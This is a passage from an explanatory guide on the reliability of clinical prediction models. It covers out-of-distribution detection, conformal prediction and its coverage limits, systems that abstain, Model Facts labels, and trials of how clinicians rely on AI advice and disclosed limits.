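A detector's performance also depends on the kind of data. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* (2026) describes a detector for software that identifies tumours from chemical marks on their DNA. This software can give a confident answer even when the tumour type was absent from its training data. The detector had an AUROC of 0.976 on an independent set of clinical samples. By contrast, *CURE-OOD* (2026) reports that, for models that predict cancer survival from CT scans, common detectors can fail to detect changes in scanner settings that make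 the predictions notably worse.

When a detector misses an unusual patient, the clinician sees a prediction as usual, with no warning. She may trust that prediction more than she would have without the detector, because the software is supposed to have checked for unusual patients.

### What a calibrated probability leaves out

Suppose a well-calibrated model gives two patients a 50% risk of sepsis. For one, the training data included thousands of patients with the same findings, and half had sepsis. For the other, the data included almost nobody similar, and the model extrapolated. Specialists call the uncertainty about the first patient *aleatoric*, meaning it comes from the case itself, and the uncertainty about the second *epistemic*, meaning it comes from the model's lack of information. Bakumenko and colleagues treat epistemic uncertainty as a reason to withhold a prediction, but a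 doctor can't tell from the percentage alone which kind is present.

The doctor may also have relevant information that is not in the model's inputs. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) says that a calibrated probability is the ideal basis for a decision only when the decision-maker has no such information. If a model gives a 10% risk to everyone with certain vital signs, that may be right on average but far too low for a patient who is grey and sweating. The doctor should then rely on what she can see.

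### Conformal prediction, step by step

*Conformal prediction* produces a set of possible diagnoses instead of one, and makes the set large enough to include the true diagnosis at a chosen rate. It works with any model. Here is the most common version, *split* conformal prediction, with 100 patients and a 10% error level:

1. Set aside 100 past patients whose diagnoses are known and whom the developer did not use to train the model. These are the calibration patients. (The word has a different meaning here from the calibration of probabilities.)
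2. Give each of them a *nonconformity score*, which measures how badly the model's output fits the true diagnosis. A simple version is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. If the patient had pneumonia and the model gave pneumonia 70%, the score is 0.30.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and find the cut-off. For *n* patients and an error level *α*, it is the score in position (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up. Here that is 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, so the cut-off is the 91st smallest score.
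4. For a new patient, calculate the score that each possible diagnosis would have if it were the true one. Keep every diagnosis whose score is at or below the cut-off.

Suppose the 91st score is 0.80, and a breathless patient arrives. The model gives 55% to pneumonia, 25% to heart failure, 12% to asthma and 8% to a clot in the lung. The nonconformity scores are 0.45, 0.75, 0.88 and 0.92, so the prediction set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

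The method works because of a simple fact about rankings. If the new patient is like the 100 calibration patients, the score of the true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of 101 places among theirs. The chance that it is no higher than the 91st is at least 91 in 101, or 90.1%. The formal guarantee is

P(the set contains the true diagnosis) ≥ 1 − *α*

and it holds even for a poor model, which will simply produce larger sets.

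The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the order of the 101 patients would not change the probability of seeing their data. The assumption would be false if, for example, the calibration patients came from last winter and the hospital has since opened a cancer unit.

The 90% describes a long run of patients, so it does not mean that this patient's set has a 90% chance of being right. Sets might be right for 99% of straightforward patients and 60% of complicated ones. Researchers sometimes blur this distinction. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a study of skin lesions, describes the method as giving an uncertainty bound for each individual that is useful for personalised care. Hullman and colleagues treat this kind of description as a misreading. They explain that guaranteeing coverage for each individual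 requires assumptions about how the data arose, and conformal prediction is designed to avoid those assumptions.

A set also doesn't rank its members or show the probabilities of the diagnoses it leaves out. The doctor treating the breathless patient can't tell from it that the model gave pneumonia twice the probability of the next diagnosis, or that it gave 8% to a clot in the lung, which can kill within hours. If she treats the set as complete, she may not look for a clot. Showing the probabilities beside the set would let her see this, though such displays may not improve decisions.

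### When 90% coverage isn't 90%

*Coverage* is the share of patients whose set contains the true diagnosis. The guarantee applies to coverage averaged over new patients and over all the groups of calibration patients that a hospital might have drawn. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object that a hospital actually calibrates the system once and then uses the same cut-off for thousands of patients. If its calibration patients happened to be unusually easy to diagnose, the cut-off will be too low for all later patients.

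Kladny and colleagues used a model that sorts microscope images of colon tissue into nine types to demonstrate the problem. They calibrated it many times with different small sets of images, aiming for 90% coverage. With 10 images per set, average coverage was above 90%, as the theory requires, but 19% of the sets gave less than 85%. The shortfall disappeared only when they used 200 images per set.

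The size of the problem can be calculated from the distribution of coverage across calibration sets of *N* patients. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives this distribution as Beta(*m*, *N* − *m* + 1), where *m* is the position of the cut-off. A Beta distribution describes a quantity between 0 and 1.

| | 20 calibration patients | 100 calibration patients |
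|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 19th smallest score | 91st smallest score |
| Distribution of coverage | Beta(19, 2) | Beta(91, 10) |
| Average coverage | 90.5% | 90.1% |
| Chance that coverage is below 85% | 17.6% | 5.5% |
| Chance that coverage is below 80% | 6.9% | 0.2% |

If a hospital calibrates the system with 20 patients, there is about a 1 in 14 chance that it will leave out the true diagnosis at least twice as often as it should. Clinicians would still see sets of diagnoses of a normal size, labelled "90%".

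*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), the standard tutorial, already contained the mathematics behind the critique and explained that coverage with one fixed calibration set depends on chance. The useful part of the critique is its warning that people in medicine, where data are scarce, may take "valid for any sample size" to mean that 20 patients are enough. Kladny and colleagues overstate slightly when they say that guarantees for a single calibration set become useful only when the set is very large. With 100 patients, a hospital could use the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st, which would leave only about a 2% chance of coverage below 90% but make the prediction sets larger. With 20 patients, even the largest score leaves a 12% chance of coverage below 90%, so a hospital with so few should not advertise a coverage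 percentage.

Adding more calibration patients doesn't fix differences in coverage between groups. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients belong to a majority group with 93% coverage and the other 100 have 63%. Overall coverage is still 90%. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) finds that several methods for protecting groups with low coverage improve it, but often by making the prediction sets much larger. Larger sets are less useful and can contain implausible answers. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the labels that several experts gave to the same cell images. The sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

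Reliability can fall much further when a model is used on a new population. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to recognise chronic kidney disease using data on 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, 62.5% of whom had the disease. Coverage was between 80% and 98% on held-out patients from the same data, but between 21% and 25% on 97 patients from Boston, 24% of whom had the disease. The gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies grew from at most 2 percentage points to about 70.

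One of the models gave each Boston patient a single diagnosis, which was right for 23.7% of them. Exactly that share had kidney disease, so the model had probably assigned the disease to everyone. Clinicians would have seen one answer that looked certain for each patient. Another model gave an empty set of diagnoses for over half of the patients, which at least lets the user see that something is wrong.

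The fall is probably too large to be typical. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston, and Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian patients. The study also defined kidney disease using creatinine, a blood measurement that was one of the inputs, so the models should have ranked patients better than chance. They didn't, which suggests a fault in converting the data. Eniolade presents the work as a stress test, not a formal validation. But a hospital that installs an outside model also has to convert its data, and can make the same kind of mistake. Good coverage before launch wouldn't rule it out. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), which used business records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, coverage ranged from 84% to 100% in validation and from 12% to 100% afterwards.

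### Systems that withhold an answer

Any of these checks can lead the system to abstain, giving no output for a patient outside its limits. COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, compares each patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis, and labels the case "indeterminate" if the data resemble neither group closely enough. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, tested the model on data from 515,720 patients at two health systems. COMPOSER withheld about 20% of predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% for those with it. Typically, only about 1% of patients with sepsis had every prediction withheld during the relevant period.

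COMPOSER also produced 77% to 85% fewer false alarms than simpler models, but it differed from them in other ways, so abstention may account for only part of the reduction. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes its introduction in two emergency departments, where 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, against 11.4% expected from earlier trends. This was a before-and-after study without a comparison group, and the fall in deaths was significant at only one of the departments. Nobody tested the model with abstention switched off, so abstention may account for only part of this result too.

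Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what a user should do differently for an indeterminate case than for a low score. This gap is serious because, if neither triggers an alert, the nurse will assume that a patient the system can't judge is fine. The researchers suggest dividing indeterminate cases by cause, so that one with many missing values could prompt further tests. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a review of software that predicts which antibiotics will fail, lists other responses to an uncertain answer: confirm it in the laboratory, refer the patient to a specialist, or start a broad-spectrum antibiotic if waiting could be fatal.

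Gárate, Chausa and colleagues (2026), in *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support*, make the reasons for abstention part of the output. Their system, described in March 2026, is for choosing an antibiotic before laboratory results are back. It first checks that the required information is present and consistent, then uses clinical rules to find suitable classes of antibiotic, and finally applies restrictions such as a preference for narrow-spectrum drugs. It either recommends a class or abstains for one of five stated reasons:

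- Required information is missing.
- The patient has a risk that the rules can't assess.
- The patient's data trigger rules that contradict each other.
- The patient falls under a written exclusion.
- Some doubt remains although the other conditions are met.

A doctor is clearly better able to decide what to do next after reading "missing information" than after reading "indeterminate". The system also always gives the same answer for the same patient, so an investigator can trace that answer to a rule.

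In return, the system helps fewer patients. Gárate and colleagues accept this and call it "transparency over coverage", where coverage means the share of cases that get a recommendation. They don't report how large that share is. They propose testing the system only on invented cases, each designed to trigger a particular rule, so the tests can't show how often real patients would trigger it. The patients who get no recommendation are likely to be those with incomplete records or several illnesses, for whom a doctor might most want advice. The system can also fail without abstaining. If nobody wrote a rule about a dangerous combination of conditions, the doctor sees an ordinary recommendation.

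### What nurses thought of three displays

Ugwu, Fritz and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups*, asked 42 nurses to judge three displays of a system's predictions. The system used motion and door sensors in older people's homes to estimate whether the resident had a urinary infection on each day. One display showed only the model's prediction. Another added a simple interval based on how much the parts of the model disagreed, and the last showed a narrower interval derived from conformal prediction. With either interval, the system returned "I don't know" when the evidence was unclear.

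The nurses rated six statements about each display, including that it was clear, that they could trust it and that it might influence their decisions. Their opinions of the plain prediction were mixed. Most disliked the simple interval, but most agreed with all six statements about the conformal interval. The simple interval led to abstention on 73% of days and the conformal interval on 22%, so of the two, the nurses preferred the one that led to abstention less often.

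They may have preferred it for the wrong reason. When the conformal system answered, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 69% for the basic model, which never abstained. Accuracy varied by about 16 percentage points between test runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance. One nurse wrote that a smaller confidence range would make the display more attractive as a diagnostic tool. But a system can display a narrow range without being accurate, and she could not have learned from the screen that more than a quarter of the answers were wrong. Another nurse made the better request, which was to see outcomes data first.

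The data were also thin, covering 117 days from eight homes, with 38 of those days from one resident. Each test run used only about 12 days. Ugwu and colleagues describe dividing the data by day, not by home, so the results may not apply to a new resident. Their published formula for the cut-off also omits the "+ 1" in the third step above. With about 42 calibration days, this lowers the guaranteed average coverage from just over 90% to about 88%. The survey recorded opinions of the displays but did not test whether the nurses made better decisions with them.

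### Too many abstentions and too few

Suppose a system gives advice on 1,000 patients and is wrong about 100 of them. It can rank the patients by uncertainty, and 40 of the errors are among the 100 most uncertain patients, 30 among the next 200, 15 among the next 300 and 15 among the remaining 400. When the system abstains, a doctor reviews the patient instead. The hospital decides that one wrong answer is as bad as having to do 10 reviews.

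| Abstentions | Wrong answers from the system | Total cost if doctors' reviews are always right | Total cost if 1 review in 10 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 60 | 700 | 800 |
| 300 | 30 | 600 | 900 |
| 600 | 15 | 750 | 1,350 |

If the doctors' reviews are always right, it is best for the system to abstain for 300 patients. Abstaining for more patients is worthwhile as long as the system would be wrong about more than 1 in 10 of them, but beyond 300 it would be wrong about only 1 in 20. If the doctors get 1 review in 10 wrong, the best number falls to 100. Abstaining for 600 patients would then be worse than never abstaining, and would leave the doctors with the most work.

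A committee can't choose a sensible abstention rate without knowing how well its staff handle the cases on which the system abstains. Staff may handle these cases less well as the rate rises, because doctors who review 600 patients are likely to make more mistakes than doctors who review 100. The hospital should also count abstentions separately for each patient group, since a system that abstains mostly for people with rare conditions leaves them with less help while its overall accuracy improves. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest tracking the rate weekly or monthly. A sudden rise may mean that the patients or the data have changed and that the model needs adjusting.

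## Showing settings and limits to clinicians

A nurse answering a sepsis alert may have only a few seconds to read the text beside it, and a doctor on a busy shift may never open a second page. A hospital therefore has to decide which of its system's known limits to show on the screen, which to put one click away, and which to teach staff before they first use the system.

### The screen, the click and the training

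The screen should show facts that are true of this patient now and could change what the clinician does next. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* (Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues, 2020) describes a model from Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital. The researchers used 75,247 hospital stays to build and test it. The model uses only data from before the doctor orders the admission, but in the live test it ran at 5 a.m. the next day, between 5 and 29 hours after admission. If a patient gets worse overnight, the morning's score will not reflect it, so a doctor reading the score needs to see when its data end.

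Facts that are the same for every patient, such as the version, the threshold, the test results for each age group and the name of whoever is responsible for the settings, can go one click away. Doctors don't need them for every decision, but one who sees three odd scores in a morning should be able to find them without phoning the IT department.

Training suits material that takes time to understand, such as why most alerts are false even when the model works as designed, or what to do when the system gives no score. It should include a few real cases that the system got wrong. It is also a good time to rule out tempting misuses, since staff tend to think of them in meetings rather than at the bedside.

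*Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026), a review, notes that when information about uncertainty is too complex or fits badly into clinicians' work, they may ignore it and treat each output as simply correct or incorrect. If a hospital puts six caveats beside a score, staff may read none of them.

### The Model Facts label

The best-known attempt to show clinicians a model's limits also came from Duke. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) proposed the Model Facts label, a single page that resembles the labels on food and medicines. The label is meant to tell front-line clinicians how and when to use a model's output, and how and when not to. The paper left open whether it should appear in the health record, in a separate application or in an online registry. The last column of the table below applies the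 division between screen, click and training.

| Section of the label | What it contains | Where a clinician needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, locale and version | Which model this is, and which hospital the label describes | One click away |
| Summary | What the model does | Training, then one click away |
| Mechanism | How the model calculates the score | One click away, but a missing input belongs on the screen |
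| Validation and performance | Test results, including local ones, with links to publications | One click away, except the share of alerts that are false |
| Uses and directions | The patients and the task the model is for | Training |
| Warnings | Where and when not to use it | On the screen whenever the patient matches one |
| Other information | Links to further detail | One click away |

Developers who publish a model most often leave out the "Uses and directions" and "Warnings" sections. The sample label, for a sepsis model, has four warnings against using the model in settings where it hasn't been evaluated, after the patient's first episode of sepsis, in an intensive care unit without further evaluation, or to assign treatment automatically. The record software can check most of these limits itself, so a hospital can go further than printing them and withhold the score from patients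 who fall outside them.

Sendak and colleagues object to including the AUROC on such a label because it gives no guidance to a clinician who has just received an alert. It doesn't account for how common the condition is or show whether the stated probabilities are accurate. Their own sample label nevertheless includes the AUROC.

A label describes one hospital, so Sendak and colleagues want each hospital that adopts a model to produce a new label. They compare the label to the local data on resistant bacteria that doctors consult before choosing an antibiotic. They also want a committee to approve the label and every user to have access to a record of its changes.

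Duke later added a few fields so that the label would cover the 31 source attributes in the HTI-1 rule, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*. Anyone may copy and adapt the template, even for commercial use, so hospitals can keep using it after the federal requirement ends. But forms tend to get longer when they have to satisfy a regulator, and the original label's main virtue was that it fitted on one page. A hospital that adopts the revised label should still write a shorter version for the ward.

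The clinicians Mingels and colleagues interviewed preferred the label's first page to the other two formats they saw, but this preference doesn't show that it improves decisions. Sendak and colleagues said that the label needed rigorous testing and that hospitals should not adopt it immediately. They pointed to the "Drug Facts" boxes for medicines, which researchers had evaluated in several randomised trials. The studies of clinicians below did not test the label in a comparable trial.

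### A warning against one particular use

The idea for the label came from a meeting where someone asked whether Duke's mortality model could be used to decide who should get a bed in intensive care. The team had already agreed that the model would help doctors start early conversations about goals of care and palliative care with high-risk patients.

According to the model's fact sheet, clinicians should not use the score to prioritise patients for intensive care or to limit anyone's treatment. The reason comes from a 2015 study of pneumonia, in which a model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true in the data because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk of death. A hospital that used the model to allocate beds would have given patients with asthma a low priority and so withheld that treatment.

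More accuracy would not have solved this problem. The pneumonia model was right about what happened to patients with asthma under usual care, and Duke's model had a good AUROC of 0.84 to 0.89 across its tests. Neither result shows what would happen if doctors changed care in response to the score. Brajer and colleagues don't know how far their model has learned effects of this kind, so the warning is a precaution. They limit the score to identifying high-risk patients for services they would otherwise have received later or not at all.

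This is a good warning because it names a use that staff had proposed, and because a doctor who knows the reason for the warning can also rule out uses that nobody listed, such as sending patients with low scores home early.

### Turning a vague warning into a usable one

Many warnings give the clinician nothing to act on. A typical one for the Duke model might read:

> Performance may be reduced in patients with incomplete data. Use clinical judgement.

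The doctor can't tell whether this patient's data are incomplete, whether the score is likely to be too high or too low, or how much worse it is. Brajer and colleagues published the figures needed to improve it. For patients with missing vital signs, laboratory results or medication records, the model's sensitivity was 33% and its specificity 99%. For patients with complete data, the figures were 57% and 94%. A usable version would be:

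> This patient had no blood results before admission. When data are missing, the score misses about 2 in 3 patients who die in hospital, so a low score is not reassuring.

The software should show this message only for the patients it describes. The message covers only low scores because specificity in this group is 99%, so false alarms are rare and a high score still deserves attention. The comparison with complete records can be one click away, since it wouldn't change what the doctor does for the patient.

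### A notice for the sepsis alert

A notice for the sepsis alert needs different wording in each of three situations. The draft below uses the figures for the second Epic model at Michigan, at a threshold of 14. Another hospital would replace them with its own.

| Situation | Notice |
|---|---|
| An alert fires | Possible sepsis. About 1 in 8 of these alerts is right. Examine the patient now. |
| First hour, no blood count | No sepsis score yet: blood count not back. This does not mean low risk. |
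| A nurse opens the sepsis panel and there is no alert | No alert. The system misses about 4 in 10 of the sepsis patients it can score. If this patient looks ill, call a doctor. |

The notice does not show the threshold or the score. One click displays both, with a reminder that the score is not a percentage. The line about missed cases appears only when a nurse opens the panel, because staff would soon stop noticing a sentence that was on every patient's screen all day.

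The riskiest line is "About 1 in 8 of these alerts is right", because a nurse who reads it may decide that the next alert is probably false and finish what she is doing first. But she will find out about the false alarms anyway. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, reports that clinicians' trust sometimes collapsed after they saw a system make errors, even when it was performing within the expected range. A nurse who expects seven false alarms for each true one has less reason to conclude that the system is broken. Testing is needed to determine which effect is larger.

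### Experiments that disclosed something about reliability

Most experiments on clinicians and predictive tools have tested the tool's advice or an explanation of it. Very few have varied what clinicians know about the tool's reliability.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of three displays for an AI prediction. The researchers gave 121 US telehealth clinicians eight online cases of sore throat, each with a photograph. For the first four, the clinicians had the Centor score, a standard checklist of signs such as fever and the absence of a cough. For the other four, they had the AI prediction with one of the three displays, assigned at random. One display gave the AI's sensitivity, specificity and predictive values beside those of a rapid strep test. Another was a bar chart of how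 much four visible signs, such as pus and redness, had contributed to the prediction. The third showed similar photographs with their diagnoses.

| | Centor score | AI with performance figures | AI with contributions of signs | AI with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strep cases identified | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Other cases correctly ruled out | 75% | 77% | 65% | 90% |
| Patients without strep sent for a test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |
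| Trust (out of 7) | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Sense of understanding the tool (out of 7) | 5.20 | 4.68 | 4.97 | 4.82 |

The rise from 10% to about 60% is weak evidence about the displays' effect. The AI stated "positive", while the Centor score gave the same kind of patient a likelihood of 11% to 17%, so most clinicians using the score answered "negative". No group saw the AI's prediction without a display. The fair comparison is between the displays, and showing performance figures did not differ significantly from showing the contributions of signs on any measure.

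When clinicians saw the tool's performance figures, they trusted it less than the Centor score and ordered more tests for patients who didn't have strep, although they agreed with its advice more often. Unfamiliarity probably explains part of this, since doctors have known the Centor score for years. But the result suggests that accurate, favourable figures may not be enough to make clinicians comfortable acting on a new tool's advice.

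The AI's advice in this experiment was always right. Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* that the results therefore can't show what would happen when the advice is wrong or uncertain, which is the case that matters most when disclosing a system's limits.

*When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that varied the amount of information directly. The researchers asked 420 US family doctors and internists to imagine using a tool called MedAssist to decide whether to prescribe an antidepressant or refer a patient for an assessment of attention deficit disorder. A randomly chosen half of the scenarios described the tool in more detail. The extra detail had no significant effect on the doctors' confidence or on how much they thought the tool improved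 care.

This null result is weaker evidence against disclosure than it seems. A good disclosure should raise doctors' confidence where a tool is reliable and lower it where it isn't, so average confidence may not change. The trial recorded doctors' self-reports and did not check whether they caught more errors. The doctors who answered, out of a sample of 10,000, may also be unrepresentative.

Showing the uncertainty of each prediction seems more promising, because it distinguishes one patient from another. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells using a model that displayed an uncertainty score. They still agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. When the display also included an explanation of the uncertainty, the experts became less confident in wrong predictions marked as uncertain. The paper does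 not report the same improvement for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. Five people are too few to settle the question, but we would expect this weakness, since an uncertainty score can't reveal an error when the score itself is low.

A study of endoscopy suggests that such scores would sometimes be informative. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) examined how doctors looked for signs of cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the lower gullet. When wrong AI output led doctors to change a decision incorrectly, they tended to be less confident, and the AI's assessment of the same images was often unstable. Displaying the AI's uncertainty might have helped in these cases, but the study did not test this.

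### Experiments with explanations

Explanations have been studied more, with fairly disappointing results. In the largest trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomised 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see AI predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians read real cases of respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician was meant to see two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

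| | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations were coloured maps on the chest X-ray showing which areas had influenced the model. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how its map highlighted the bones, whose density reveals age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. With the biased models, adding explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The explanations may have helped modestly, but they clearly did not restore most of the accuracy lost to the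 biased models.

To benefit from the map, clinicians had to notice that the model was relying on bone, realise that this made no sense for pneumonia, and then discount the prediction. A disclosed limit such as "This model reports pneumonia too often in patients over 80" would have saved them that work. The trial did not test such a sentence, so its result is evidence against using explanations as a safeguard, but not against disclosing limits.

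Smaller studies also found that explanations add little to the advice itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and an explanation, but the last increase was not statistically significant. The six ophthalmologists in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025) were only slightly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone, although they worked faster.

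In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians became significantly more confident when they could inspect the reasons for a prediction, but their diagnoses did not significantly improve. The study presents the added confidence as trust that doctors built through checking, although it is equally consistent with false reassurance.

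### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

A single figure for accuracy mixes two failures. A clinician can over-rely on the system, by abandoning a right answer when the advice is wrong, or under-rely on it, by keeping a wrong answer when the advice is right. To separate them, researchers record an answer before the advice appears and another afterwards, and calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the clinician corrected ÷ all wrong first answers for which the advice was right

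relative self-reliance = right first answers that the clinician kept ÷ all right first answers for which the advice was wrong

A perfect user scores 100% on both. Someone who always follows the system scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who ignores it does the reverse.

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured both rates in 223 German dermatologists, who judged whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, asked 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students to make diagnoses from 21 photographs of eardrums, then to look at the same photographs again with invented AI probabilities. For three of the photographs, these probabilities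 favoured the wrong diagnosis. The same two rates can be calculated from the counts that Hedman and colleagues published.

| | Dermatologists | Eardrum study |
|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, advice right | 1,384 | 1,530 |
| Corrected | 139 (10%) | 784 (51%) |
| First answer right, advice wrong | 569 | 322 |
| Kept | 487 (86%) | 148 (46%) |

The dermatologists hardly used the system. Correct advice led them to fix 139 wrong answers, and wrong advice led them to change 82 correct answers to wrong ones. The net gain was 57 correct answers in 5,352 decisions, which matches the 1% improvement that Küper and colleagues report. More experienced dermatologists relied on the advice less.

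The eardrum participants were much more easily swayed by both right and wrong advice. Their accuracy rose from 67% to 83% when the advice was right and fell from 41% to 25% when it was wrong. (The published counts imply 78%, not 83%, so the true rate of correction is probably somewhat above 51%.) Not every change was due to the AI, since people also corrected 44 wrong answers when the advice was wrong. The invented AI always displayed probabilities, so seeing them did not stop wrong advice from misleading people, though there was no comparison group without them.

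The difference between the studies probably has a lot to do with the participants. The dermatologists averaged 15 years' experience and were working in their own specialty, while the eardrum group included students and was right only 64% of the time unaided. But accuracy on the three misleading photographs also fell among doctors with at least 11 years of practice, from 56% to 36%, about as steeply as among the students.

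*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports striking figures from very little data. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each read four children's records, two of them with software that underlined relevant behaviour and suggested a decision. They were right 62.5% of the time when the suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Trainees never decided correctly when the suggestion was wrong, while fully trained clinicians did so two-thirds of the time.

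The 40.0% is 4 decisions out of 10, and the trainees' 0% is 0 out of 4. Six of the ten decisions concerned one child, whose record still contained a sentence saying the child had autism, which the researchers had meant to delete. The software suggested no autism, and only two of the six participants got it right. But three of the six who read the same record without the software also got it wrong, so the case was misleading for other reasons too. The more useful finding may be that participants were about as confident when the software was wrong as when it was right, even though the software was fairly transparent. They could see which sentences had led to each suggestion and could adjust how strict the software was.

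*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians discover a system's errors by working with it. In the study, 105 doctors treated 60 fictitious patients one after another and saw the result after each decision. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

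The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both. They had treated nearly everyone in the first group, so they had only about three untreated patients for comparison. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the doctors failed to realise it. Vinas and colleagues had not told them how well the AI had been tested. It would have been easy to add a sentence saying that nobody had tested it, and a trial of that sentence's effect would be worthwhile.

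### Matching the disclosure to the failure

Ignoring correct advice can lead to more errors than following wrong advice, although it looks less serious. In the dermatology study, dermatologists left 1,245 errors uncorrected when they ignored correct advice and made 82 new ones when they followed wrong advice. A warning that made them all more cautious about the advice would have prevented some of the 82 but left even more errors uncorrected. Sepsis alerts are different because most are false and a missed case can be fatal. Each hospital has to find out which failure is more common and more harmful with its own system and staff.

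Warnings that appear only for certain patients are the most promising way to reduce over-reliance. A warning such as "Blood count not back" lowers trust in one patient's score without lowering trust in the others. However, staff may take the absence of a warning as a guarantee that the score is right. Uncertainty scores work in a similar way but fail when the system gives a wrong answer with low uncertainty. A warning against a particular use, such as rationing intensive care beds, prevents a kind of mistake that no score for an individual patient can detect.

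General performance figures can raise or lower clinicians' trust, but they don't show which output is wrong. They may help clinicians who underestimate the system, as many of the dermatologists apparently did, especially if the figures compare it with similar clinicians on the same task, though the strep experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Practice cases with the right answers revealed might be more persuasive, because clinicians would see their own errors beside the system's. In the experiment by Vinas and colleagues, by contrast, each doctor saw the outcome of only one choice per patient.

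Trainees and senior staff may need opposite messages. In the autism study, trainees followed wrong suggestions, while trained clinicians were right only 56% of the time when the software was right, so they apparently ignored some correct suggestions. The study was tiny, but it is a reason to report any test's results separately by experience level.

### Testing a notice before release

A hospital can test a draft notice in a few weeks, using past patients whose outcomes it knows.

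1. Show the notice to a dozen clinicians for as long as they would see it at work, then take it away and ask what they would do. A good question is "The blood count isn't back and there is no alert. What does that tell you about the patient?" Anyone who answers "low risk" has misread it. If several do, rewrite the notice before going further.
2. Prepare cases with right and wrong outputs. Some of the wrong ones should fall outside the stated limits, where the notice ought to help. Others should fall inside them, to show whether staff trust the system too much when no warning appears.
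3. Assign clinicians at random to the new notice or to a vague one of the same length, such as "Use clinical judgement". If both have the same effect, the specific information isn't doing anything.
4. Record each clinician's decision before and after the output appears, and calculate the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance separately. Record tests and referrals as well.
5. Count the alerts and the time that staff spend on each.
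6. Tell everyone afterwards which outputs were wrong, so that nobody takes a planted error back to the ward.

A realistic test plants errors about as often as the system makes them in practice. If half the outputs in the test are wrong, participants will soon learn to distrust a system that is normally wrong a tenth of the time. For an alert like Michigan's, however, a realistic test would contain about seven false alerts for every true one.

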